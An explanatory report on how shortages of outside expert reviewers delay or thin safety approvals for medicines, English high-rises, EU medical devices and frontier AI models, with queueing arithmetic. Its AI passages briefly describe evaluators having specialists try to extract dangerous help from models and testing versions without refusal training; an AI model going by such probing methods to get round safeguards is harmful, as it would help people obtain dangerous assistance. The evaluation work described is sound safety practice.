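# How scarce external expert reviewers affect the timing of safety-critical approvals

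## What do external reviewers do, and why are there so few?

An authority usually has to approve a new medicine before it is sold or a tower block before it is built, and it often relies on outside specialists to examine the safety evidence. These *external reviewers* work for neither the applicant (the company or person seeking approval) nor the body that decides. In artificial intelligence, they are called *evaluators*, and they test AI models or examine the safety practices of the companies that build them. Few people can do this work, and their availability affects both when decisions are made and how much checking is done first.

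External reviewers do different work in different fields. On a high-rise, a structural engineer checks the calculations meant to show the building will stand, and a fire engineer checks where the smoke will go. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests AI models, some of them before release. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, staff ask a model large sets of questions, give it tasks to carry out on its own, have specialists try to get dangerous help from it, and compare how people perform with and without it. The institute valued outside testing because it lets someone with no stake in companies' claims check them, but it thought the science was too young to certify any model as safe.

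### One approval from application to decision

When a company that has developed a new medicine applies for a licence in the European Union, a committee at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) judges the evidence and adopts an opinion, and the European Commission then issues the licence based on that opinion. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the committee has up to 210 days of active assessment. Two members and their teams first assess the evidence separately, and colleagues criticise their reports. By day 120 the committee has a list of questions for the company, which usually takes three months to answer. A second round ends by day 180, most often with a list of outstanding issues and about another month for replies. At this stage the committee may call in outside doctors, scientists or patients as an advisory group. The group answers the committee's specific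 questions, its chair reports back, and the committee adopts its opinion by day 210.

The company controls when it applies, how good its file is and, with the committee's agreement, how long it takes to answer questions. The committee decides what to ask, what opinion to give and whether to consult outside experts, who control only their own answers.

Day 210 is a *goal date*, the date by which a regulator has committed to decide. The three months the company has to answer are a *clock stop*, a pause in the official count of review time. Because of such pauses, a 210-day review usually takes about a year.

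The outside group's work is an *advisory review*: it informs the decision, but the deciding body need not wait for it or follow it. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, runs advisory committees on the same principle, with outside experts giving advice and the agency making the final decision. It approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, despite a "no" vote from its committee. (On paper these advisers are not quite outsiders, since the FDA hires them as "special government employees", but their main careers lie elsewhere.)

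A *gating review*, by contrast, must finish before approval or release. England requires one for residential buildings of at least 18 metres or seven storeys. A developer may not start construction until the Building Safety Regulator has approved the design, at a stage called gateway 2. A member of the regulator's staff leads the assessment, but approval also depends on the work of a building inspector and engineers, who have typically come from local councils, fire services and private firms.

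The most advanced AI models only partly fit this pattern, because the company that wants to release a model also decides whether to release it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, use outside assessments "where appropriate", according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). The developer therefore also decides whether to have an outside review.

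*Queueing time* is how long a case waits before a reviewer starts on it. Construction News described a high-rise application from April that still had no complete review team the following February, because the regulator had not found a structural engineer. The *review window* runs from when a reviewer first gets access to the case to the date findings are due. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, had a window of four business days with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

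The *default on expiry* is whether an application is approved, refused or left waiting if time runs out before the review is finished. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an application to test a new drug in people takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency orders a hold, so the default is approval.

### Why the pool is small

Few people have the knowledge these reviews require. England has about 4,200 registered building control inspectors, but only 600 have the class of registration required for high-rises, according to the regulator's two senior witnesses in the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). AI model evaluation is an even smaller field, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

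Most people with the necessary expertise work for applicants, who need it every day, while a regulator needs it only when a case arrives. New safety rules can make these experts scarcer by raising demand from applicants and the regulator at the same time. After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, the new law required developers to do far more design work before construction and required a review of that work. According to HKA's *Higher-Risk Buildings (HRB) Gateway Regime Delays*, demand for fire engineers, structural engineers and inspectors rose across the industry just as the regulator was trying to borrow them. HKA is a consultancy that sells advice on such projects, but the regulator's own witnesses described much the same problem.

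Independence rules then exclude many of those who remain. People who work for the applicant cannot review its application, and applicants rarely show confidential files to a rival's engineers. US law restricts advisers from taking part in matters that affect their own finances, though it allows waivers. In AI the ties are often personal. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers. METR, a prominent evaluation non-profit, has disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies.

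Pay also contributes to the shortage. Public bodies and non-profits seldom match what a drug company or an AI laboratory offers, and the rules that protect reviewers' independence can also limit their income. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes nothing from others, and never accepts funding that depends on the results. England's regulator may charge only enough to recover its costs. Developers have offered to pay extra for speed, but Philip White, the regulator's chief inspector, doubted that this would do much more than create a two-tier service. He also said there are not enough inspectors. Higher fees can move inspectors from one project to another, but they can't quickly increase the number of trained inspectors.

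Access restrictions further limit who can review. Some work, particularly in nuclear power and defence, requires a security clearance, and much of the rest requires reviewers to accept confidentiality terms. When the AI Security Institute tested unreleased models, it gave each company and exercise a code name and restricted information to listed staff who needed it, so a capable outsider who was available could not simply join in.

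The people who pass all these tests also have other jobs. A former director of the FDA's drug centre wrote in an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, that committee members have only days to get through a company's briefing material, on top of their "day jobs". England's regulator cannot see its outside inspectors' diaries or schedule work in them.

None of these filters needs to be severe for the result to be tiny, because they multiply. The numbers in this example are invented.

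| Filter | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | (starting pool) | 200 |
| Is independent of the applicant | 1 in 4 | 50 |
| Is willing, on the pay and terms offered | 1 in 4 | 12 or 13 |
| Is free this month | 1 in 3 | about 4 |

The calculation is 200 × ¼ × ¼ × ⅓ ≈ 4.2 available reviewers. Each share applies only to the people who passed the line above, so nobody is excluded twice. Training another 50 people would add one available reviewer, if the same shares held. Raising the independent share from a quarter to a half would add four. In a pool of four, losing one reviewer to illness or a competing case removes a quarter of the capacity.

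A review that needs several kinds of expert at once is even more vulnerable to shortages. *Gateway approvals* (Oram, 2026) lists a case officer, an inspector, and three kinds of engineer (structural, fire, and mechanical and electrical) on a typical high-rise team. The full team can form only when the scarcest of these specialists is free.

### Delays that have other causes

A decision may be late because the regulator is short of its own staff, rather than because external reviewers are scarce. England's Building Safety Regulator made about 50 decisions a month in late summer 2024 and 209 in August 2025. Chris Griffin-McTiernan, its deputy director of operations, credited the rise to a recruitment drive. Decisions can be refusals, so approvals may not have quadrupled. Still, hiring more people at the regulator would have done little if a shortage of outside specialists had been the only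 constraint.

Poor applications also cause delays. About 40% of high-rise applications failed a basic check for the right documents, and the regulator refused another 30% after technical assessment. Some contained smoke models in which the smoke went into the fire exits. The regulator has an interest in blaming applicants, and Oram, an architect's technical director, points out that the system began with no guidance on what a good application looked like. Medicines face similar delays. Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* reported that in 2022 European medicines spent longer, on average, in clock stops (pauses in assessment) than being assessed by regulators. EMA has since cut the average extension to those pauses by 18% (Sharma, 2025, *EMA Slashes Average Clock-Stop Extensions By 18% To Speed Up Drug Reviews*).

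A reviewer may also be available but lack the access needed to do the review. To find out what an AI model can do, the AI Security Institute wanted a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, as well as discussions with the company's technical staff. An evaluator who gets only the public version can spend months on it and still miss what the model could do once someone gets around its safeguards. England's building regulator had a similar problem when two building control providers stopped offering the service. It took over fifty projects with none of the earlier assessment work, so its teams had to start the assessments over.

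One way to separate these causes is to ask whether another qualified reviewer would shorten the wait. Another reviewer would not help when a case is waiting for the applicant's answers or for missing files. But Griffin-McTiernan also told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that an initial assessment needing 40 hours of a specialist's time, or one working week, could take more than eight weeks to come back. Most of the other seven weeks were queueing time, which another specialist would have reduced.

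In practice, the causes reinforce each other. Each incomplete application goes back to the same outside specialists at least twice, and every round takes hours they need for other pending cases.

### Delay or thinner review

A shortage of reviewers delays approval if approval has to wait for the review, and makes the review less thorough if the release date is fixed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a proper review takes 200 hours and the available reviewers can give 20 hours a week between them. If approval has to wait for the review, it comes after ten weeks. If the release date is fixed at four weeks from now, the reviewers complete only 80 of the 200 hours. With half as many reviewers, approval would take twenty weeks in the first case, and in the second the release would go ahead on the same day after only 40 hours of review.

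In England, a shortage of specialists has contributed to long waits for high-rise approvals. The legal limit for a new-build decision at gateway 2 is 12 weeks, but at the end of 2025 the median for the older cases was 37 weeks, according to Oram. Some of the delay also came from problems with the applications and with the regulator's own staffing.

OpenAI went ahead with the release of GPT-6 Astra after a shortened review by SecureBio. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio narrowed its assessment and ended up with four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A shortage of reviewers may not have caused the short window. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

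Reviewers who are short of time usually drop the slow, human work first. The AI Security Institute sorted its tests into tiers. Automated tests ran in a few days but gave low confidence that they had found the limits of a model's abilities. The deepest work, with full expert probing and sometimes trials on human volunteers, could take several weeks. An evaluator with four days can run the automated tests but do little of the deepest work.

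When a gating review has a deadline, the effect of a reviewer shortage depends on what happens when the deadline passes. The shortage causes delay if the applicant must keep waiting. If the deadline's passing means approval, as with the FDA's 30 days, the deadline works as a fixed date, and officials who run short of time must order a hold or let the trial begin based on what they have managed to read. Regulators can also meet a deadline by refusing applications quickly. Witnesses from England's regulator said it could have met its time limits by rejecting every incomplete application at once, but that nothing would then have been built.

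An agency can also skip advisory review altogether. According to PharmTech's *FDA Abandoning Expert Reviews*, the FDA held seven advisory committee meetings between the change of administration in January 2025 and September 2025, compared with 22 in the same period a year earlier. The head of its drug centre called the panels redundant and a great deal of work for the company and the agency, and did not cite a lack of experts.

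Delay is much easier to measure than thin review, since a regulator can count the weeks and a parliamentary committee can ask about them. Outsiders can tell that a review was thin only if the reviewer reports how much time was available and how the shortage affected the findings. SecureBio requires this in its own public reports, which is how its four days of review time became known.

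## Why does a small pool of reviewers cause long and unpredictable waits?

If a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the simplest model of a queue predicts that a new case will wait on average four times as long as a review takes. The reviewer has the equivalent of one free day a week, but cases arrive unevenly. Sometimes three come in the same fortnight, or one takes months longer than expected, and the reviewer can't use last month's idle days to catch up.

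### One reviewer, one queue

Suppose a single reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, independently of each other, and review times follow an *exponential distribution*, so most are shorter than average and a few are very long. Under this distribution, the average time left in a review is the same as for a new one, however long it has already lasted. Real reviews don't behave quite like this, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic short.

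*Utilisation*, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the share of the reviewer's available time that work already takes up, and S is the average length of a review. A new case must wait for every case ahead of it, and each adds S to the wait on average, including the one already under review. The average wait W is therefore S times the average number of cases ahead.

*Little's law* supplies that number. According to *Lecture Notes 4AB00*, a course text on manufacturing systems, the average number of jobs in any stable system equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time each one spends there. Here each case spends W + S in the system, and the arrival rate times S is simply ρ. So W = ρ × (W + S), which rearranges to:

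W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × S

For reviews that average three weeks, the results are as follows.

| Utilisation | New cases a year | Average wait | Cases that start at once | Cases that wait over 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.4 | 4.5 weeks | 40% | 1% |
| 80% | 13.9 | 12 weeks | 20% | 11% |
| 90% | 15.6 | 27 weeks | 10% | 33% |
| 95% | 16.5 | 57 weeks | 5% | 58% |

Fewer than two extra cases a year raise this reviewer's utilisation from 80% to 90% and more than double the average wait. One more case a year doubles the wait again. Working without a break, the reviewer could finish just over 17 cases a year, so if 18 or more keep arriving each year, the queue grows without limit.

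The average wait is also a poor guide for an individual applicant. At 80% utilisation, half of all cases start within about seven weeks, but one in nine waits more than 30. The reviewer is equally skilled and equally busy in both situations, so the difference comes from who else happened to apply and how complicated their cases were.

These figures are for a reviewer who works on cases full time, which many outside experts don't. If the reviewer can give only one day a week, a review that needs three weeks of full-time work takes 15 weeks. At 80% utilisation of that day, the average wait becomes 60 weeks.

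### What variation adds

In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that works for other patterns of arrivals and review lengths:

W ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × S

The new middle term measures variation. Each c is a *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean, with cₐ for the gaps between arrivals and cₛ for the lengths of reviews. A teaching note from WDI Publishing describes the formula as the product of terms for variability, utilisation and service time. In the simple model both coefficients equal 1, so the middle term drops out. The approximation works best for a busy reviewer, the case that matters here.

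Under Kingman's formula, less variable review times can make the queue much shorter even if the reviewer stays just as busy. If every review took exactly three weeks but cases still arrived at random, the middle term would be a half, and the average wait at 80% utilisation would fall from 12 weeks to six. Bunched arrivals lengthen the wait. If review times varied as before but applicants rushed to file ahead of a rule change, raising cₐ² to 3, the average wait would rise from 12 weeks to 24.

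Repeat reviews also lengthen the wait by adding work. Suppose a reviewer would be busy 60% of the time if every case passed on the first review, but one in four fails and needs a full new review, with the same chance of failing again. Each case then takes four weeks of work on average instead of three. The reviewer is now busy 80% of the time, and the average wait rises from 4.5 weeks to 16.

### Sharing a queue

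When two reviewers have separate queues, one can be idle while cases wait for the other. A shared queue prevents this. For two reviewers sharing a queue, the general formula in *Multi-machine systems*, a chapter of lecture notes on queues, gives an average wait of ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × S, where ρ is utilisation and S is the average review time. At 80% utilisation and three weeks a review, the average wait is about 5.3 weeks, compared with 12 weeks for separate queues.

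Waits fall further as the pool grows. At 90% utilisation, the chapter's figures imply an average wait for a three-week review of 27 weeks with one reviewer, about 13 with two, under five with five, and two with ten. When ten reviewers are all working on three-week reviews, one finishes about every two days and can start the next case. A large organisation can therefore keep its reviewers busy 90% of the time without long waits, but an authority that sets the same target for its only reviewer should expect applicants to wait about half a year on average.

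However, this gain depends on leaving reviewers some free time. If managers respond to the shorter queue by cutting staff until ten reviewers together have only a tenth of one person's time to spare, the average wait is about 29 weeks, slightly longer than with one reviewer who is busy 90% of the time.

Pooling can also increase delays when cases differ greatly in size. *Multi-machine systems* compares two servers at 80% utilisation, with half of the work coming from small jobs and half from big ones. When big jobs took five times as long as small ones, the average job still finished sooner with shared servers. When they took ten times as long, the average job spent 6.4 service times in the shared system and 5.0 in the separate ones, because both shared servers could be busy with big jobs while many small ones waited. An authority whose reviewers handle both minor amendments and entire designs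 may do better to reserve one reviewer for the amendments.

A larger pool shortens waits only if its reviewers are interchangeable. A fire engineer can't take over a structural engineer's case, and a reviewer who used to work for an applicant can't review that applicant's case. A pool of ten reviewers may therefore work as several separate queues, each with only one or two reviewers.

### Assembling a team

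Some reviews, such as those of English high-rises, can't start until several specialists are free at the same time. Suppose five specialists each become free after an independent, exponentially distributed wait that averages two weeks. The team will wait longer than two weeks on average, because it can't start until the last of the five is free.

The average is easiest to find in steps. With five people still busy, the first becomes free after 2/5 of a week on average. Because of the odd property of the exponential distribution, the other four then have as long to wait as if they were starting afresh, so the next becomes free after another 2/4 of a week. Continuing in this way gives:

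2/5 + 2/4 + 2/3 + 2/2 + 2/1 ≈ 4.6 weeks

The chance that all five are free within two weeks is about 10%, and about one team in eleven takes more than eight weeks to assemble. The calculation also assumes that people who become free stay free. The five would spend a combined total of nearly 13 weeks waiting for their colleagues, which is a serious loss of time when specialists are scarce. If the authority lets them take other work in the meantime, some will be busy again by the time the last one is free, and the wait gets longer.

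If one kind of specialist is scarcer than the rest, recruiting more of that kind shortens the wait most. If one of the five has an average wait of six weeks and the other four still average two, the team is ready after 7.4 weeks on average. Halving the wait for the scarce specialist saves more than two weeks, compared with one week from halving it for all four of the others.

### Fitting a review into a fixed window

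A fixed date limits how much of the review gets done. If reviews average three weeks and their lengths are exponentially distributed, the share that finish within t weeks is 1 − e^(−t/3). About 28% of reviews would finish within one week, and it would take nearly seven weeks for 90% to finish.

Even 28% is probably too high, because an exponential distribution includes many very short reviews, and serious safety work usually has stages that nobody can skip. If a review has three consecutive stages, each with an exponential length averaging one week, the whole review still averages three weeks, but only 8% of reviews finish within one week.

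All these figures are for a reviewer who starts on the first day. If the reviewer is already 80% busy with other cases and takes them in order, only about 6% of new three-week cases will be finished within a week of arriving. Using the full window requires booking the reviewer in advance, and the reviewer has to keep that time free even if the case arrives late.

### When only one person is qualified

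If there is only one qualified reviewer, reviews stop whenever that person is unavailable. Suppose a sole reviewer who is normally 90% busy is ill for four weeks. About 3.6 weeks of new work arrives in the meantime, and after returning, the reviewer has only a tenth of each week to spare for it. The backlog takes about 36 weeks to clear, compared with six if the reviewer were normally 60% busy.

Long absences also lengthen waits more than short ones that add up to the same total. *Lecture Notes 4AB00* compares two machines that are each out of action a quarter of the time. One breaks down rarely, for about four hours on average, and the other often, for about 40 minutes. The squared coefficient of variation of their job times is 6.25 for the machine with rare, long breakdowns and 1 for the other. With random arrivals, Kingman's formula then gives an average wait about 3.6 times as long for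 the machine with long breakdowns, even though both have the same capacity. Parental leave or a serious illness lengthens the wait for a sole reviewer in the same way. In a pool of ten, the other nine would absorb most of the absent reviewer's work.

If the only expert has advised the applicant, the conflict of interest prevents them from reviewing the application, however long the authority waits. The authority must then waive the conflict, accept someone less qualified, decide without outside advice or leave the application undecided.

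Europe's medicines committee can compare two separate assessments of each application, but an authority with a single expert gets only one, and its officials may not know enough to question it. If the review takes twice as long as planned, they can't easily tell whether the case was difficult or the reviewer was slow.

### Where the model goes wrong

People work at different speeds depending on how busy they are, but in the formulas above the average review time stays the same however many cases are waiting. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, studied what happened when a large American teaching hospital got busy. They used records of about 17,000 trips by porters moving patients around the building and 2,740 admissions for heart and chest surgery, and adjusted for factors such as the route and how ill the patient was.

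Both groups sped up when they were busier. When load rose by 20%, porters made their trips about 3% faster. When the surgical unit was 10% fuller, stays were about 20% shorter, a reduction of more than two days. The difference may arise because a porter can walk faster but still has to get the patient to the right ward, while a surgical unit can send people home early. Kc and Terwiesch found that the unit did discharge patients early, and linked this to a small rise in deaths. Reviewers are more like the surgical unit, since they can usually stop before they have checked everything.

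Reviewers also have a strong reason to shorten their reviews. If the reviewer at 90% utilisation, with an average wait of 27 weeks, cut each review from three weeks to two and a half, utilisation would fall to 75% and the average wait to 7.5 weeks. Applicants would notice the shorter wait immediately, but they probably wouldn't notice what the reviewer had left out.

The faster pace didn't last. In the surgical unit, a week with load 1% above average was associated with stays about 2% longer for the patients admitted after it. A 10% rise in this sustained overwork was associated with a 2% rise in the likelihood of death. These associations come from a single hospital, and unmeasured factors may explain part of them. But *Past the Point of Speeding Up* describes a similar limit in a study of several hospitals. As those hospitals filled, stays got longer, then shorter as staff sped up, then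 longer again once staff could no longer compensate.

The hospital evidence closest to a reviewer's work is about paperwork. *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement* (Powell, Savin and Savva, 2012) studied the trauma department of a large city hospital, which received 47.8% more on average for patients classified as "high-severity". Despite this incentive, the share of patients given that classification fell substantially as the discharging doctor's workload rose, even after accounting for differences between patients. The most likely explanation is that busy doctors documented complications less thoroughly. A hurried reviewer could miss a complication in a safety file in the same way, though none of these studies looked at safety reviewers.

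Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues (2018) point out in a review that researchers know much less about how workload affects the speed of work than about how the speed of work affects queues. Still, Delasay Sorkhab (2014), in *Essays on Queueing Systems*, used a mathematical model and simulations to show that planners who ignore workload's effect on speed when deciding how many people to hire can make staffing decisions that swing back and forth. An authority might see its reviewers coping with a busy spring, conclude that it has enough of them, and face delays in the autumn when they tire.

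Applicants also choose when to file, so their cases don't arrive at random. Some hold back when they hear that the queue is long, which makes it shorter than the formula predicts. Others file incomplete applications early to get a place in line, and the reviewer then has to look at them twice. Competing companies may also want decisions at about the same time, so their cases arrive together when the reviewer is least able to take them.

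Urgent cases often go ahead of the rest, but this doesn't add any reviewing capacity. Suppose one reviewer is busy 80% of the time with three-week reviews, and a quarter of the cases are urgent. An urgent case goes to the front of the queue but doesn't interrupt a review in progress. The formula in *Multi-machine systems* gives an average wait of three weeks for urgent cases and 15 weeks for ordinary ones, while the average over all cases stays at 12 weeks. If half the applicants get their cases classed as urgent, the average wait rises to four weeks for urgent cases and 20 weeks for the others.

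## How do regulators set timetables when outside experts are few?

When the outside experts a regulator wants aren't free before its promised decision date, it can decide without them, pause the official count of days, postpone the deadline for a whole industry, or ask the experts to examine less. Drug regulation in the United States, drug regulation in Europe, the EU's medical device rules and American nuclear licensing each provide an example of one of these approaches. None of the approaches adds reviewers, so either someone has to wait or some checking is left undone.

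### The clock runs, and the experts fit in if they can

Drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency commits to goal dates. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the goal is usually a decision within ten months of the end of a 60-day filing period, or six months if the drug has priority. If the date passes without a decision, the drug stays unapproved. The FDA has good reasons to avoid missing these dates, because it reports how often it meets its goals and negotiates the terms of the fee programme with the industry every five years.

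Any advisory committee meeting has to fit inside this period. The FDA doesn't have to call one, but Pink Sheet's *US FDA Advisory Committee Freeze Raises Concerns Of Delayed, More Controversial Approvals* (2025) reports that it often does for new active ingredients, or when the benefits and risks don't point clearly to a decision. The meeting is typically four to six weeks before the goal date, so staff have that long to use the advice. The FDA must announce the meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 15 calendar days ahead, and usually does so two or three months ahead.

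The FDA has to arrange for its experts well before the goal date, when its decision is due. With the usual notice, it announces the experts' meeting about three to four and a half months before that date. If it gives only the legal minimum notice and holds the meeting four weeks before the goal date, it still has to announce the meeting about six weeks before the goal date. By the day of the meeting, the agency also needs enough members who know the disease, are free that day and have passed the conflict-of-interest checks. If it can't get them, it can hold the meeting closer to the goal date, decide late, or drop the meeting.

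Pink Sheet's *Delayed Advisory Committees Need Not Worry Sponsors Too Much*, written during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that only about 15% of advisory committee meetings since January 2015 with a vote on approval fell near the FDA's goal date. The FDA approved the products discussed at these late meetings at about the same rate as all the products that went before its committees. That is reassuring for companies, but it isn't much help in judging the quality of the review, because the approval rate could be the same whether staff had absorbed the late advice or had already made up their minds.

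Regulators can leave very little time between an expert meeting and the target date for a decision. In 2026 the FDA scheduled a committee meeting on RP1, a melanoma treatment from Replimune, for 30 July, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*. The goal date was 2 August, three days later. The agency had already rejected RP1 twice, so its staff knew the file well, but three days is little time to follow up new questions from the advisers.

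The FDA let the date slip instead with Rexulti, a psychiatric drug that Otsuka and Lundbeck wanted to sell for post-traumatic stress disorder. In January 2025, Otsuka announced that the agency would miss its 8 February goal date because it planned to hold a committee meeting, which didn't take place until July. According to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026), the advisers voted 10–1 that the companies had not shown the drug worked for the disorder, and the FDA rejected the application in September, about seven months after the original date. FDA staff might have rejected it in February without the committee, but the delay at least gave them a clear outside opinion first.

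### A year with few meetings

Early in 2025 the US health department restricted its agencies' outside communications. The FDA took this to limit its ability to publish the Federal Register notices it needed to hold committee meetings, and it postponed or cancelled some of them, Pink Sheet reported. The cause was administrative, so more experts would not have helped. But the goal dates did not change, so the FDA faced the same choice it would have faced in a shortage of experts. Reshma Ramachandran of Yale University feared that when FDA reviewers disagreed about a product, the agency would rush its decision to meet the goal date instead of asking a committee.

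A shortage of experts affected at least one meeting that went ahead on time. In May the FDA's cancer committee discussed four drug applications in one session without some of the expertise it was supposed to provide, because a hiring freeze had stopped the agency from recruiting temporary members who specialised in the diseases concerned. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, a BioSpace article, quotes an insider who called the result "absolute chaos".

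After the Rexulti meeting in July 2025, no FDA advisory committee considered a drug application until 30 April 2026, though the vaccine advisers met twice in between to choose strains for the coming seasons. The investment bank Jefferies counted seven committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought with April review* (2026) reports that the total number of meetings fell 65% from 2024 to 2025. The two counts evidently cover different sets of meetings, but both show a steep drop.

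Jefferies found that the FDA also went against its advisers more often in 2025, on three of seven votes, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. It approved two drugs its advisers had voted against and rejected one they had supported. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend towards more disagreement.

Officials argued that committee meetings weren't worth the time. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, thought the agency should consult committees on general questions, such as what a trial for a class of drugs ought to measure. He also argued that publishing the letters explaining the FDA's rejections would give the public much the same insight as a meeting. In early 2026 another senior official told reporters that meetings were costly and slow, that companies put great effort into choosing who spoke at them, and that some panel members hadn't done the reading.

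The committees that review medical products had a modest combined operating cost of about $10.6 million in fiscal 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Policy Entrepreneurship for Regulation, Delivery, and Evaluation of Medical Products*. In the federation's interviews, members complained that they had too little time to deliberate, couldn't ask the FDA clarifying questions and received no training when they joined. If some advisers were unprepared, the FDA's arrangements may have been partly responsible. Giving advisers more time and training would help, whereas cancelling a meeting removes their advice altogether.

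Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said it was extremely useful for staff to learn what other experts thought before making a final decision. A published rejection letter can't do that because it comes after the decision. PharmTech adds that committees let outside experts ask the company questions the FDA may not have considered, and often help settle disagreements among FDA staff. These seem the stronger arguments. Tidmarsh's answer addressed what the public learns from a meeting but not what the FDA learns.

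The shortage of experts explains only part of the gap. Kristina Capiak, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, suggested that tighter limits on advisers with industry ties had reduced access to specialised knowledge. She also pointed to turnover at the top of the FDA, where the drug centre had its fifth head in 16 months. Another executive thought the FDA, with its faster internal reviews, often reached an answer before anyone could organise a public meeting.

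Events since then suggest that the leaders' attitude mattered most. The cancer committee met on 30 April and voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca drug and 7–1 for another, as McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*. After the commissioner and the head of the biologics centre left, their temporary successors said they wanted more meetings. The FDA then scheduled two sessions of its gene therapy committee within two days, although that committee had only four standing members.

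### The clock stops while the applicant catches up

EMA usually stops its 210-day clock twice while the company answers questions. If the company gets an extra three months to answer, patients wait three months longer for a decision, but the official day count stays the same. Medicines are not approved automatically when the 210 days run out. If the answers don't satisfy the committee when the clock restarts, the committee can adopt a negative opinion, and companies that expect one often withdraw their applications first.

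Stopping the clock gives outside advisers more time, since a group that meets during the second pause uses none of the 210 days. It helps the main assessors less, and the timetable has no equivalent pause for when they have too much work. They work for national medicines authorities and handle European applications alongside their other duties. When a company asks for more time, they have to set the file aside and return to it months later, perhaps just as another one arrives.

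*EMA concerned about MAA delays, working on solutions* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that 42% of applicants in 2023 asked for a longer clock stop because their data were insufficient to answer the committee's questions. EMA introduced a standard form for such requests and began to apply its 2009 guideline more strictly. It no longer grants extensions for problems that result from an immature file or that the company could have foreseen before applying. A company that files too early now risks a refusal instead of a longer pause, which gives it a reason to finish its work first.

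The other complaint is that companies don't submit applications when they said they would. EMA assigns assessors to a medicine before the application comes in, so a late filing leaves them with nothing to assess in the time they set aside. Companies submitted 57% of applications on time in the second half of 2025, according to *EMA sees slight improvement in approval submission predictability, reversing trend* (Taylor, 2026). EMA compared this with 48% in 2023, though in 2024 it had given a figure of only 35%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. About a quarter of filings slipped into the following year.

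When only 57% of applications arrive on time, it is hard for a team to plan its work. If it expects four applications in a year and each has an independent 57% chance of arriving as promised, the chance that all four do is about 11%. Delays also tend to be long. In the same period, 15 applications were delayed once, by 5.7 months on average. Another seven were delayed twice, and the second delay added 3.4 months on average.

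Notice matters almost as much as the delay, because an assessor who hears early can take other work. Companies gave EMA an average of 51 days' notice of a delay, and in one case three days. More than 60% of delays came with less than 60 days' notice, and fewer than 10% came with the 90 days that EMA considers more acceptable. It's hard to fill the gap at short notice, since the next company's file probably isn't ready either. When the late application arrives, it may overlap with work the team had already planned for that month. Arrivals become more variable, which under Kingman's formula lengthens waits even if the assessors have no more work over the year.

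EMA can do little when companies change their planned submission dates. It emails them three months before the planned date to ask whether they will keep it, and more than 90% reply. Of those that changed their date, 73% gave a justification, but EMA felt it lacked the real reasons for the delays. It has no legal power to enforce anything stricter and is waiting for new EU pharmaceutical legislation. Until then, companies can reserve scarce assessment time and fail to use it without penalty from the agency.

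### The deadline moves for a whole industry

In the EU, private certifiers known as *notified bodies* check most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. National authorities appoint and supervise them. The manufacturer chooses a notified body and pays it to examine the technical file and the factory's quality system. The body then issues or refuses the certificate that the device needs to go on sale, a decision the FDA's advisers never make.

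The EU tightened the rules with Regulation 2017/745, which took full effect in May 2021. The shortage arose because devices already on sale under old certificates would need new ones, after a more demanding review, and the notified bodies had to qualify again before they could issue any. The old certificates would expire by 26 May 2024 at the latest, and a manufacturer without a new one by then would have to stop putting the device on the market.

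By late 2022 it was clear that most manufacturers wouldn't meet the deadline. In its January 2023 proposal to change the dates, the European Commission reported that 36 notified bodies had qualified. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. At the same rate, they expected to reach about 7,000 certificates by May 2024. Nearly 23,000 old certificates had been in force in April 2022, and about 17,000 of them would expire in the first five months of 2024. The EU didn't need a new certificate for every old one, because manufacturers would have dropped some of these products anyway, but the gap was still far too large to close in 17 months.

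In March 2023, legislators adopted Regulation 2023/607, which moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for most of the highest-risk devices and to the end of 2028 for the others. Without the extension, hospitals would have lost devices that they used every day, many of them with long safety records. The regulation cited both the notified bodies' limited capacity and manufacturers' lack of preparation.

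To get the extra time, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by 26 September 2024. It also couldn't make significant changes to the device's design or purpose, and the device couldn't pose an unacceptable risk. These conditions stopped companies from ignoring the new rules for another four years. They also gave every manufacturer the same application deadline, which tends to bunch applications together and lengthen the queue.

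The extension let an older device that was still waiting for review in May 2024 stay on sale for up to four and a half years longer without a certificate under the stricter rules. Otherwise, it would have had to leave the market. A new device had no old certificate to extend, so its manufacturer had to wait for a notified body before selling it. The shortage therefore put new devices at a disadvantage to established ones, even when the new devices might have been safer.

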